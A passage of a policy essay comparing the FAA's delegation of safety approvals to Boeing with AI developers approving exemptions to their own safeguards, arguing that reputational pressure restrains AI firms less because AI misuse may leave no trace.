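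Defenders of delegation can also cite aviation's safety record. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. This is decent evidence that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but better training, maintenance and air traffic control may explain much of this record. The figure also leaves out the Lion Air crash in October 2018 because it counts only US carriers.

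The company also suffers when its approvals go wrong, and it might have more to lose than an outside approver. Boeing's best-selling aircraft was still grounded 18 months after the second crash, which hurt the company far more than any of the FAA's fines. But the prospect of such losses didn't deter Boeing, perhaps because the people under schedule pressure thought a crash was very unlikely.

Concern for their reputation may restrain AI developers even less. Investigators can usually identify the aircraft within hours of a crash and recover its flight data. After an outbreak or a network attack, they might never learn that the culprit used an AI model, let alone that someone had approved an exemption. The developer's logs might be the only evidence, and the developer keeps none for customers with zero data retention.
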